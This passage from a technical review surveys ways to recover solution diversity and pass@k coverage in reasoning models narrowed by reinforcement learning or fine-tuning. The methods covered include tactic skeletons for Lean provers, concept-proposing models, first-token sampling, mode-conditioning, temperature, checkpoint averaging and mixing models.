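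These calculations assume that a verifier can pick out a correct answer. Wang and colleagues show that varied prompts may not help under majority voting, because the vote converges on whichever answer is most common across the prompts. Varied approaches did improve majority voting in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, probably because the wrong answers there differed from one another.

### From irrelevant comments to proof tactics

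In *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, Burton (2026) compared several kinds of prompt on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, the reinforcement-learning version of the prover that Kruszewski and colleagues started from. The model was tested on miniF2F, a set of 244 theorems to prove in Lean, many of them from competitions.

With the ordinary prompt, the model proved 38 theorems with 16 attempts per theorem, and 42 with either 32 or 64. Burton then wrote a list of 15 "skeletons", 14 of them common opening tactics and one of them empty. The tactics include simplifying the goal, introducing the theorem's variables, and trying to settle an inequality by linear arithmetic. Each attempt began the proof with the next skeleton on the list, which was the same for every theorem. With the skeletons, the model proved 55 theorems with 16 attempts per theorem, 58 with 32, and 60 with 64.

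| What changed from attempt to attempt | Theorems proved in 16 attempts |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant comment, such as "approach alpha" | 25 |
| Only the random seed | 38 |
| The wording of the instruction | 38 |
| A comment suggesting a tactic | 48 |
| The opening tactic | 55 |

Varying the prompt wasn't enough by itself, since paraphrases left the total unchanged and irrelevant comments lowered it by a third. Comments helped when they suggested something to try. In the skeleton run, the sixteenth attempt left the opening blank and added a comment suggesting simplification. That attempt alone proved eight theorems that the ordinary prompt had missed.

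The list helped because the model varied its first tactic little on its own. In up to 64 ordinary samples per theorem, it used a median of two different first tactics, and for 49% of theorems it used only one. Three tactics accounted for 65% of all its openings. Some of the listed tactics can finish an easy proof by themselves, so Burton checked whether the model had contributed anything. In 21 of 24 new proofs, it had to add substantial steps of its own.

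The gain of 17 theorems, or 45%, comes from the best of three seeds. All three improved, with an average gain of 12.3 theorems, or 34%. The plateau at 42 comes from a single seed. Nearly all the added theorems were easy ones, which other provers had proved in at least three of four comparison runs. None were among the 117 theorems that all four runs had failed to prove. Burton notes that provers combining reinforcement learning with tree search, including this family, have passed 60% on miniF2F, while this set-up reached 17% with the ordinary prompt. Some of the improvement may therefore come from repairing a poor set-up rather than from restoring lost strategies.

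The results for other provers were mixed. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, also trained with reinforcement learning, went from 126 theorems to 127, though these included three that no comparison run had proved. Goedel-Prover, trained only by SFT, proved ten fewer theorems on average. Burton suggests that skeletons help models that reinforcement learning has narrowed, and points out that the first prover's base model proved no theorems. But DeepSeek fine-tuned that model on written proofs before reinforcement learning, and the fine-tuned version could already prove many theorems. Comparing against the base model therefore can't show which stage narrowed the openings.

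Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming. They had GPT-4o-mini write 100 solutions to each problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. Pass@100 was 82.1% with the ordinary prompt, 81.6% with added nonsense text and 82.6% when each prompt gave the model a different role, such as "mentor" or "innovator". It rose to 89.9% when the prompts contained different problem-solving instructions.

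In a further experiment, they added five kinds of text, varying in relevance, to mathematics and programming prompts. Ideas about how to solve the problem helped most, ahead of loosely related ideas and rephrasings of the question. Irrelevant ideas about baking and word-for-word repetition of the question didn't help. This fits the theorem, because irrelevant text can lower the quality of each attempt, while repeating the question is unlikely to change the model's approach.

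### Asking for another method

A prompt writer can ask for a different method without knowing anything about the problem, but the model then has to find the alternative itself. Zhou and Li added such a request to the prompts of their PPO-trained Countdown model. On 100 test problems with 64 samples each, solution coverage rose from 0.111 to 0.125, an increase of 0.014 (confidence interval 0 to 0.038). Each sample is generated without access to the others, so even a model that follows the request may pick the same second method every time.

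*Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by showing the model the reasoning it should depart from. The method, DART, starts from a failed solution and splits it into steps. It picks steps where the model was uncertain, favoring early ones, and asks the model to replace each with a step based on a fundamentally different strategy. Later requests also include the replacements already tried. The model then continues from each new step under the ordinary prompt.

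DeepMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems. Of the problems that the model's default response failed, DART solved 37% more than drawing the same number of fresh solutions did. However, DART's prompts include the correct answer. This is reasonable for DART's purpose of producing training data, but a user with an unsolved problem doesn't have the answer.

A test on MATH500 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separates the two effects. Simply resampling the chosen steps solved 148 problems that the default response had missed. DART solved 170 with the correct answer in the prompt and 155 or 158 without it, depending on whether the model first wrote a plan for the new step. Asking for a different strategy therefore solved about seven to ten more problems, and including the answer solved another 12 to 15.

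### Naming a concept

A more specific prompt names an idea for the model to use, such as a theorem or a way of setting up the problem. In GuidedSampling (Handa et al., 2026), one language model proposes concepts and another writes solutions based on them. Handa and colleagues reported that this worked better than ordinary repeated sampling.

*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) attributes that advantage to a weak baseline. The original comparison used a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.5. Top-p restricts each choice to the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches the given threshold. At 0.5, any token with a probability above 50% is certain to be chosen, so repeated samples can hardly differ wherever the model is fairly confident.

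Labiad and colleagues repeated the test on MATH500 with five sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, pairing each size as concept proposer with each size as solver. They raised the temperature to 1.0 and top-p to 0.95 for both methods. Concepts lowered pass@50 in 24 of the 25 pairings, by up to 2.2 points, and raised it by 0.1 in the other. The Qwen models proposed only one or two concepts per problem on average, which left little variety to use. But Llama-3.2-3B, which proposed about three, also did slightly worse with concepts (86.7%) than without (88.1%).

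The criticism applies to some prompt methods more than others. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo on programming problems at temperatures from 0 to 1.2. The best pass@10 with varied roles was 15.9% higher, in relative terms, than the best with the ordinary prompt. Burton sampled only at temperature 0.6. The paraphrase test shows that the skeletons' content mattered at that setting, but a higher temperature might have closed part of the gap.

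MATH500 also leaves little room for improvement, since ordinary sampling already solved 89% to 96% of the problems within 50 attempts. Labiad and colleagues therefore turned to harder problems and had the concept model list up to ten concepts in a single response, so that the earlier concepts were in its context when it proposed the next one. They then split the samples evenly among the concepts. On MATH problems that a given model had failed 100 times, this raised pass@50 in 22 of 25 pairings, by up to 9.7 points, without any training.

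The next step was to train the concept model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each problem, it wrote eight lists of concepts. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, whose weights stayed fixed, then wrote 128 solutions for each list. In the best version of the method, a list's reward was the success rate of its best concept, and GRPO used these rewards to update the 7B model. The test set was 1,000 other DeepMath problems, each of which the 32B model had failed to solve in 128 attempts.

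| What the 32B model received with the problem | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.23% | 19.0% |
| Ten general hints, the same for every problem | 0.32% | 22.6% |
| Concepts from the untrained 7B model | 0.77% | 28.9% |
| Concepts from the untrained 32B model | 0.82% | 33.8% |
| Concepts from the trained 7B model | 2.18% | 39.2% |

The ordinary prompt solves 19% of the problems it had previously failed 128 times, because a fresh set of samples sometimes succeeds by chance. Choosing problems this way favours any other prompt, since they were selected for the ordinary prompt's failures. A better control pairs each problem with the trained model's concepts for a different problem, which produced a pass@128 of 23.9%. The remaining 15 points of the gain must come from concepts that fit the problem.

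Spreading the samples over several concepts was also essential. Pass@128 was 22.7% with all 128 samples on one concept and 39.8% with the samples spread over ten, while pass@1 hardly changed. Using one concept produced about as many correct solutions in total, but they covered fewer problems.

Labiad and colleagues also give a formula that helps explain why concepts work better on hard problems than on easy ones. If M concepts share the samples equally and concept j leads to a correct solution with probability p_j, the set is worth as much as a single prompt with a success rate of

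p_eff = 1 − [(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_M)]^(1/M)

Suppose one of ten concepts solves the problem 20% of the time and the other nine never do. Then p_eff is 1 − 0.8^(1/10), or 2.2%. The ten concepts together beat an ordinary prompt that solves the problem 1% of the time, but do much worse than one that solves it 30% of the time.

The trained concept model also helped Llama-3.3-70B, which was not used in the training. Pass@128 on the same problems rose from 26.2% to 34.3%, compared with 28.9% when Llama wrote its own concepts. Only 0.44% of the concepts contained the answer. At inference, writing the list takes less than a quarter as much compute as one solution by the 32B model. Training takes far more, because each problem requires 1,024 solutions from the 32B model every time it appears.

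It is less clear how many different strategies the concepts produce. For a probability problem about drawing beads from a bag, the untrained method produced a tree diagram, a step-by-step calculation of each transition and a Markov chain, which all lead to much the same calculation. Labiad and colleagues report more varied reasoning with concepts, but they measured variety with embeddings, which also vary with phrasing. The experiments also don't compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, so they can't show whether the concepts recover strategies that training had suppressed.

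### Fixing the opening

On Countdown, Zhou and Li could list every opening that leads to a solution. They took up to three of the trained model's failed responses to each problem, added each workable opening in turn, and let the model continue. Compared with ordinary sampling limited to the same number of tokens, this raised solution coverage by 0.077 and found solutions in 0.43 more families per problem. The coverage gain was more than five times the gain from asking for another method, but the comparison is inexact because this test covered the 128 problems on which the model sometimes failed, while the earlier test covered 100 problems.

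The same procedure made no difference when applied to the checkpoint from step 50, before the model's range of openings had narrowed. This is good evidence that the procedure works by restoring openings the model had stopped using. But some of the gain may come from continuing a failed response instead of starting again, since continuing helped in an earlier test even with no opening added.

An opening has to be quite specific to have this effect. After a failed attempt, the model reached a solution in a chosen family 1.5% of the time when the added text was only an invitation to try again. Adding the family's first number left the rate at 1.5%, and a general plan raised it to 2.3%. A completed first calculation, such as "4 * 7 = 28", raised it to 21.1%. In a separate test, forcing a different operator after the model's usual first number lowered coverage by 0.007.

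*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* describes a way to vary openings without a solver. The method picks the first token of each sample from the model's eight most likely, with equal probability, and the model continues from there. If the most likely token has a probability of 99%, ordinary sampling starts at most 1% of responses with one of the other seven, while this method starts seven out of eight responses with one of them.

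The researchers tested the method on GSM8K with two small models at various points in SFT. Late in SFT, pass@k at larger k declined under ordinary sampling but stayed substantially higher with varied first tokens. The method also did better than raising the temperature, most clearly with 8 to 32 samples. A higher temperature makes every token more random, including those in the middle of a calculation, while this method changes only the first token. The models had not gone through reinforcement learning, so these tests don't show whether the method works as well on the narrowing that RLVR causes.

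The first token of a response can change the model's style of reasoning, though not necessarily its mathematical method. Models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions tended to check and revise their work when a response began with "Okay" or "Alright", and to work straight through the problem when it began with "To". Revising improved accuracy on mathematics benchmarks and on arithmetic in unusual number bases, but lowered it on simple questions about capital cities.

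In *Know Thy Reasoner*, Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) had the model write 32 longer openings, each up to 256 tokens. They kept the six that differed most according to the model's token probabilities, and used the remaining attempts to revise failed solutions or branch from them. On very hard DeepMath problems, this mostly helped or made no difference for instruction-tuned and RLVR-trained models, but often made base models perform worse. Base models already vary their approaches, so restricting them to six openings can hurt more than it helps. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of choosing the openings from the effect of the revision that followed.

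### Training a model to follow a strategy label

Models don't always follow a request to use an unlikely strategy. Wu and colleagues therefore train them to follow such requests, using a method called mode-conditioning. During SFT, each example begins with a label for the strategy its solution uses, such as "[Mode 1]" or "[Mode 2]". When sampling, the user splits the attempts equally among the labels. A variant trains a separate model on each strategy's examples.

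They first tested this on Countdown with two search methods. Depth-first search follows one line of calculation as far as it can before backing up, while breadth-first search compares several partial calculations at each stage. Because search budgets were limited, some problems could be solved by only one of the methods. A model trained on unlabelled examples of both usually favoured one method on any given problem, and often did so even when the training data contained equal numbers of each. With labels or separate models, each method got close to half of the samples. Separate models raised pass@1024 by up to 8 points on ordinary test problems, and by up to 20 on problems chosen because only one method could solve them.

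For mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned from solutions by two stronger teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and the labels recorded which teacher had written each solution. On AIME 2025, mode-conditioning needed only 256 samples to match the pass@1024 of training on the unlabelled mixture. However, AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and with so many samples lucky guesses inflate both scores. The teacher's identity is an imprecise label for a strategy, since two teachers may use the same method in different styles.

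When the data has no labels, the researchers group examples by the direction in which each one would change the model's weights, so nobody has to name what the solutions in a group have in common. On the mixed-teacher data, the groups matched the teachers almost perfectly. On a general math collection with no known strategies, the grouping raised pass@k by up to 10%.

The gains partly survived reinforcement learning. After it, starting from separate models gave the same pass@1 on MATH500 as starting from one standard SFT model, but higher pass@k for two or more samples. Wu and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning with labels. They expect that it would also need to reward the model for following its label, because otherwise the model might learn to ignore the label.

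### What a useful prompt contains and who supplies it

A prompt helps if it commits the model to a concrete step or idea that the model would rarely choose, that suits the problem, and that the model can carry through. Supplying such a step takes knowledge, and a wrong suggestion can make the model less likely to succeed. In Zhou and Li's test on the problems their model had lost, adding an opening that couldn't lead to a solution lowered the success rate of continued attempts from 11.7% to 6.9%.

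The methods get this knowledge from different places. Zhou and Li's solver had already solved the problem, so their experiment explains the loss but offers no practical remedy. An expert had to write Burton's list once, and it could serve every theorem because many Lean proofs begin with one of a few commands. Ordinary mathematics has no such short list. A concept model can write suggestions for each new problem, but training it required problems with known answers. Mode-conditioning needs examples of each strategy before SFT and can't later use a strategy missing from those examples. Varying the first token requires no knowledge of the strategies, but it gives the least control over which one the model uses.

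For a user with a verifier and a hard problem, the most practical choice is probably to have a model list several specific ideas in one response and divide the samples among those ideas. This is more likely to waste samples on problems that the ordinary prompt solves fairly often, so it makes sense to try ordinary sampling first.

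## Temperature, saved checkpoints and mixed models

Changing the prompt requires some idea of what to suggest. Other remedies instead change how software samples from the model or which weights it uses. They need no further reinforcement learning, but most require something ordinary users don't have, such as an earlier checkpoint.

### Why temperature affects the arithmetic too

Sampling at temperature T raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T. At T = 2, odds of 100 to 1 become 10 to 1. This makes both rare strategies and mistakes more common, because the same rule applies at every position.

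Suppose only strategy B solves a problem, and the model chooses B with its first token 1% of the time. The solution then takes 100 more tokens. The model picks each one correctly 99.9% of the time, and a single wrong token ruins the answer.

| Temperature | Starts B | Completes B, having started it | Solves in one sample | Solves in 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 44.1% |
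| 1.5 | 4.5% | 36.9% | 1.6% | 65.5% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 4.4% | 0.4% | 22.9% |
| 2 for the first token, then 1 | 9.1% | 90.5% | 8.3% | 99.6% |

Raising the temperature moderately helps here, but raising it further does more harm than good. Flattening only the probability distribution over strategies works far better, but it requires knowing where in the response the model chooses its strategy.

### What temperature recovers

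On Countdown, Zhou and Li raised the temperature of their final PPO checkpoint from 0.7 to 1.0. With 64 samples for each of 100 test problems, solution coverage rose from 11.1% to 12.7%, and pass@1 fell from 27.8% to 26.4%.

That test understates what temperature can do when combined with a filter on unlikely tokens. One such filter, min-p, excludes tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. In a separate sweep with 320 samples per problem, the usual settings gave a pass@1 of 28.4% and a coverage of 10.8%. At T = 2 with no filter, pass@1 fell to 0.9%. With min-p at 0.05, pass@1 was 23.8% and coverage was 19.4%. That coverage is somewhat inflated because it was the best of 20 settings on the same problems, and it is still far below the step-50 checkpoint's 33.7%.

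Raising the temperature does little once the alternative strategies have almost no probability, because odds of a million to one against them at T = 1 are still a thousand to one at T = 2. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with Dr. GRPO and sampled it at six temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0. PCMD never exceeded 0.021 on the four ModeBench tasks with enough correct responses to measure it. The model trained with replay reached a PCMD of 0.56 on graph colouring and 0.49 on Countdown at T = 1.

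Frontier models responded in different ways. For GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning turned off, the researchers drew eight responses to each of 480 problems.

| Temperature | Accuracy per response | pass@8 | Distinct modes in 8 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.1% | 65.6% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 59.1% | 75.2% | 0.96 |
| 1.5 | 57.7% | 79.8% | 1.13 |
| 2 | 55.9% | 79.4% | 1.15 |

The gain from T = 1 to T = 2 is modest. Turning reasoning on helped much more, giving a pass@8 of 98.1% and 1.62 modes on the same problems. Raising the temperature of Grok 4.3 from 1.0 to 1.5 lowered its accuracy by 2.3 points and had no clear effect on the number of modes. The same change lowered Kimi K3's accuracy from 96.6% to 21.3%, as 696 of its 960 responses ran until they hit the length limit.

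### Averaging the weights of two checkpoints

An early checkpoint often has more variety and a late one more accuracy. Weight averaging combines them into a single model by averaging each weight:

w = δ × w_early + (1 − δ) × w_late

Wortsman and colleagues introduced the technique in 2022 as WiSE-FT, averaging the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of the original to improve performance on unfamiliar data. Dang and colleagues instead averaged later SFT checkpoints with the one from the end of the first epoch, usually with δ = 1/2.

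For Gemma-2-2B on GSM8K, the averaged models' pass@1 and pass@k both kept rising with longer SFT, whereas the ordinary checkpoints' pass@k peaked early. No ordinary checkpoint, sampled at any of four temperatures from 0.7 to 1.6, matched the pass@k of the final averaged model. On MATH500, the averaged model did 5% to 7% better than the last checkpoint when answers were selected from the samples by a scoring model or majority vote. Averaging the checkpoints from the third and last epochs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions improved both pass@1 and pass@k on AIME 2024.

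The two terms of the pass@2 formula given earlier are the average error and the variation in success rates between problems. Sampling the last Gemma checkpoint at T = 1.5 reduced the variation but raised the average error, while averaging the weights reduced both.

A rough estimate suggests why. Suppose the late checkpoint chooses strategy A over strategy B by 99 to 1, while the early one chooses them equally often. Suppose also that the late checkpoint gets each token of the calculation right 99.9% of the time and the early one 99.5%. If the averaged model's token scores lie halfway between those of the two checkpoints, its odds are the geometric mean of theirs. It then starts B 9.1% of the time, as the late checkpoint does at T = 2, but completes 80% of those attempts correctly, compared with 4.4% at T = 2. Averaging partly reverses what training changed and preserves what the two checkpoints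 have in common. Real networks are not linear, so the averaged model's scores need not lie halfway.

Averaging models can restore variety only if at least one of them still has it. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) merged models trained with RLVR on different subjects. The merged model was more accurate with one sample, but its coverage did not measurably grow.

### Blending only some layers

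Zhou and Li applied the idea to reinforcement learning and compared it with other ways of using the step-50 checkpoint. They used 50 problems to choose the settings and tested them on the other 100, with 64 samples per problem.

| Change to the step-275 model | pass@1 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Mix in step 50's token scores, final answer only | 26.9% | 10.5% |
| Mix in step 50's token scores, reasoning only | 27.7% | 12.4% |
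| Average layers 20 to 28 with step 50 | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Draw half the samples from step 50 | 16.1% | 21.1% |

Averaging nine of the layers raised coverage by 4.1 points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 6.9) with no measurable loss of accuracy (the change in pass@1 was between −0.9 and +6.5 points). Mixing the token scores directly, which is closer to the rough calculation above, raised coverage by only 1.3 points, so that calculation is at best part of the explanation.

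Stopping training earlier might have worked about as well as blending. The step-150 checkpoint from the same run had a pass@1 of 32.3% and coverage of 15.2%, measured with more samples on all 150 problems. The layer result also comes from a single run. The researchers repeated some of these tests on the GRPO model, but not the layer blend.

### Dividing samples among checkpoints

Drawing 32 samples from each checkpoint (the last row of the table) gave the largest gain in coverage, 10.0 points. Pass@1 fell to 16.1% because it averages an accurate model with an inaccurate one, but someone who wants a single answer can still take it from the late checkpoint. The drop matters more for a majority vote, because half the votes now come from a model that is right about 5% of the time.

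The test does not include an important comparison in which all 64 samples come from step 50. With 320 samples, that checkpoint covered three times as many solutions as step 275 and solved every problem that step 275 solved. For this run, a user with a verifier and a large budget might do best to ignore the late checkpoint.

A split is more useful when each checkpoint solves problems that the other misses. As with the even split between strategies in the previous section, the two halves' chances of failing multiply, which gives the geometric mean of the two checkpoints' chances of failing with all 64 samples. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average, so a split always does at least as well as the average of the two checkpoints. It can beat the better checkpoint only if the two have different strengths. Suppose there are two problems, and each checkpoint solves a different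 one 5% of the time and never solves the other. With 64 samples, either checkpoint alone solves 48% of the problems on average, and the split solves 81%.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, found that checkpoints from the same training run solve different problems. They saved eight checkpoints while training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and took one answer per problem from each, always choosing the most likely next token. The final checkpoint solved 39.7% of OlympiadBench, but 58.7% of the problems had a correct answer from at least one checkpoint. Some of that gap is ordinary fluctuation on problems near the limit of the model's ability.

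The fairer test gives both methods the same number of samples. Cycling through the eight checkpoints raised pass@64 over the final checkpoint alone by more than 19 points on AIME 2024, 13 on AMC 2023 and 4 on AIME 2025. The AIME gains amount to about six problems in 2024 and one in 2025. Majority voting also improved by 7 to 8 points. As in the Countdown test, the comparison was only with the final checkpoint, so it doesn't show whether one well-chosen earlier checkpoint would have done as well.

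### Combining different models

Two separately trained models may concentrate on different solutions. Suppose one model gives solution A 95% of the time and B 5%, and another does the reverse. Eight responses from either model contain 1.34 distinct solutions on average, while four from each almost always contain both. If both models gave A 95% of the time, splitting the eight responses between them would not increase the average number of distinct solutions.

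d'Aliberti and colleagues tested this with the seven frontier models described earlier, which form 21 pairs. For each pair, they compared four responses from each model with eight from one. Every pair found more modes than the average of its two members, by 0.12 to 0.27 modes per problem. The geometric-mean argument guarantees an improvement of this kind, since it applies to each mode separately, so the size of the gain is more informative than its consistency. Ten of the 21 pairs also found more modes than either member alone, and for nine of them the confidence intervals supported this. In the other eleven, a user would have done at least as well by drawing all eight responses from the more varied model.

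The added model also has to be good enough. Li and colleagues compared three checkpoints from their own run with a mixture of the final checkpoint, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. With 64 samples and a majority vote, the checkpoints scored 4 to 9 points higher.

### Switching models within a response

Earlier experiments showed that a few tokens from a trained model can make a base model much more accurate. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, also measured coverage. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base alongside a GRPO-trained version and sampled from the base model except where the two models' most likely next tokens differed, which was about 4% of the time. In those places, the researchers used the trained model's token. The table shows results on 120 AIME problems.

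| Source of the responses | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Both, switching between tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |

The combination kept nearly all the accuracy gain, and its pass@256 was 6.1 points higher than the trained model's (interval 0.8 to 11.0). Its lead over the base model was about as large but less certain. Mixing whole responses, with 92% from the trained model, gave the same pass@1 but a pass@256 of only 61.5%. Changing the trained model's temperature to 0.4 or 0.8 lowered its pass@256.

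Much of this advantage disappears when both methods use the same amount of compute. Both models must process every token of a combined response, so 128 combined responses take roughly as much compute as 256 from the trained model alone. The combined responses solve 61.0% of the problems, and the trained model's solve 61.4%. Zhang and colleagues present the method as a way to study what training changed, not as a practical decoder. It does show that a model can use most of the trained model's better decisions without becoming as uniform.

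### Access and cost

| Remedy | What it requires | Computing per response |
|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | A setting that the provider exposes | Unchanged, unless responses get longer |
| Averaging weights or layers | The weights of two related checkpoints | Same as one model |
| Dividing samples among checkpoints | Every checkpoint, stored and ready to run | Same as one model |
| Dividing samples among models | Access to each model, but not its weights | Depends on the models |
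| Switching between tokens | Both models' token probabilities at every step | Both models run throughout |

Storing checkpoints costs a developer little. At two bytes per weight, a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint takes about 14 gigabytes, and eight take about 112. Li and colleagues reduced this with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, so each checkpoint contains only the added weights. On AIME, sampling from eight such checkpoints still beat using only the last one, although they came from SFT, not reinforcement learning.

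Access to checkpoints is the greater obstacle, because many developers release only a final model or no weights at all. Someone using a hosted model can adjust the temperature, if the provider allows it, or send some requests to a second model. A developer with saved checkpoints has better options, and can start by measuring each one's pass@k. If an earlier checkpoint has the right balance of accuracy and coverage, the developer can use it without blending models.
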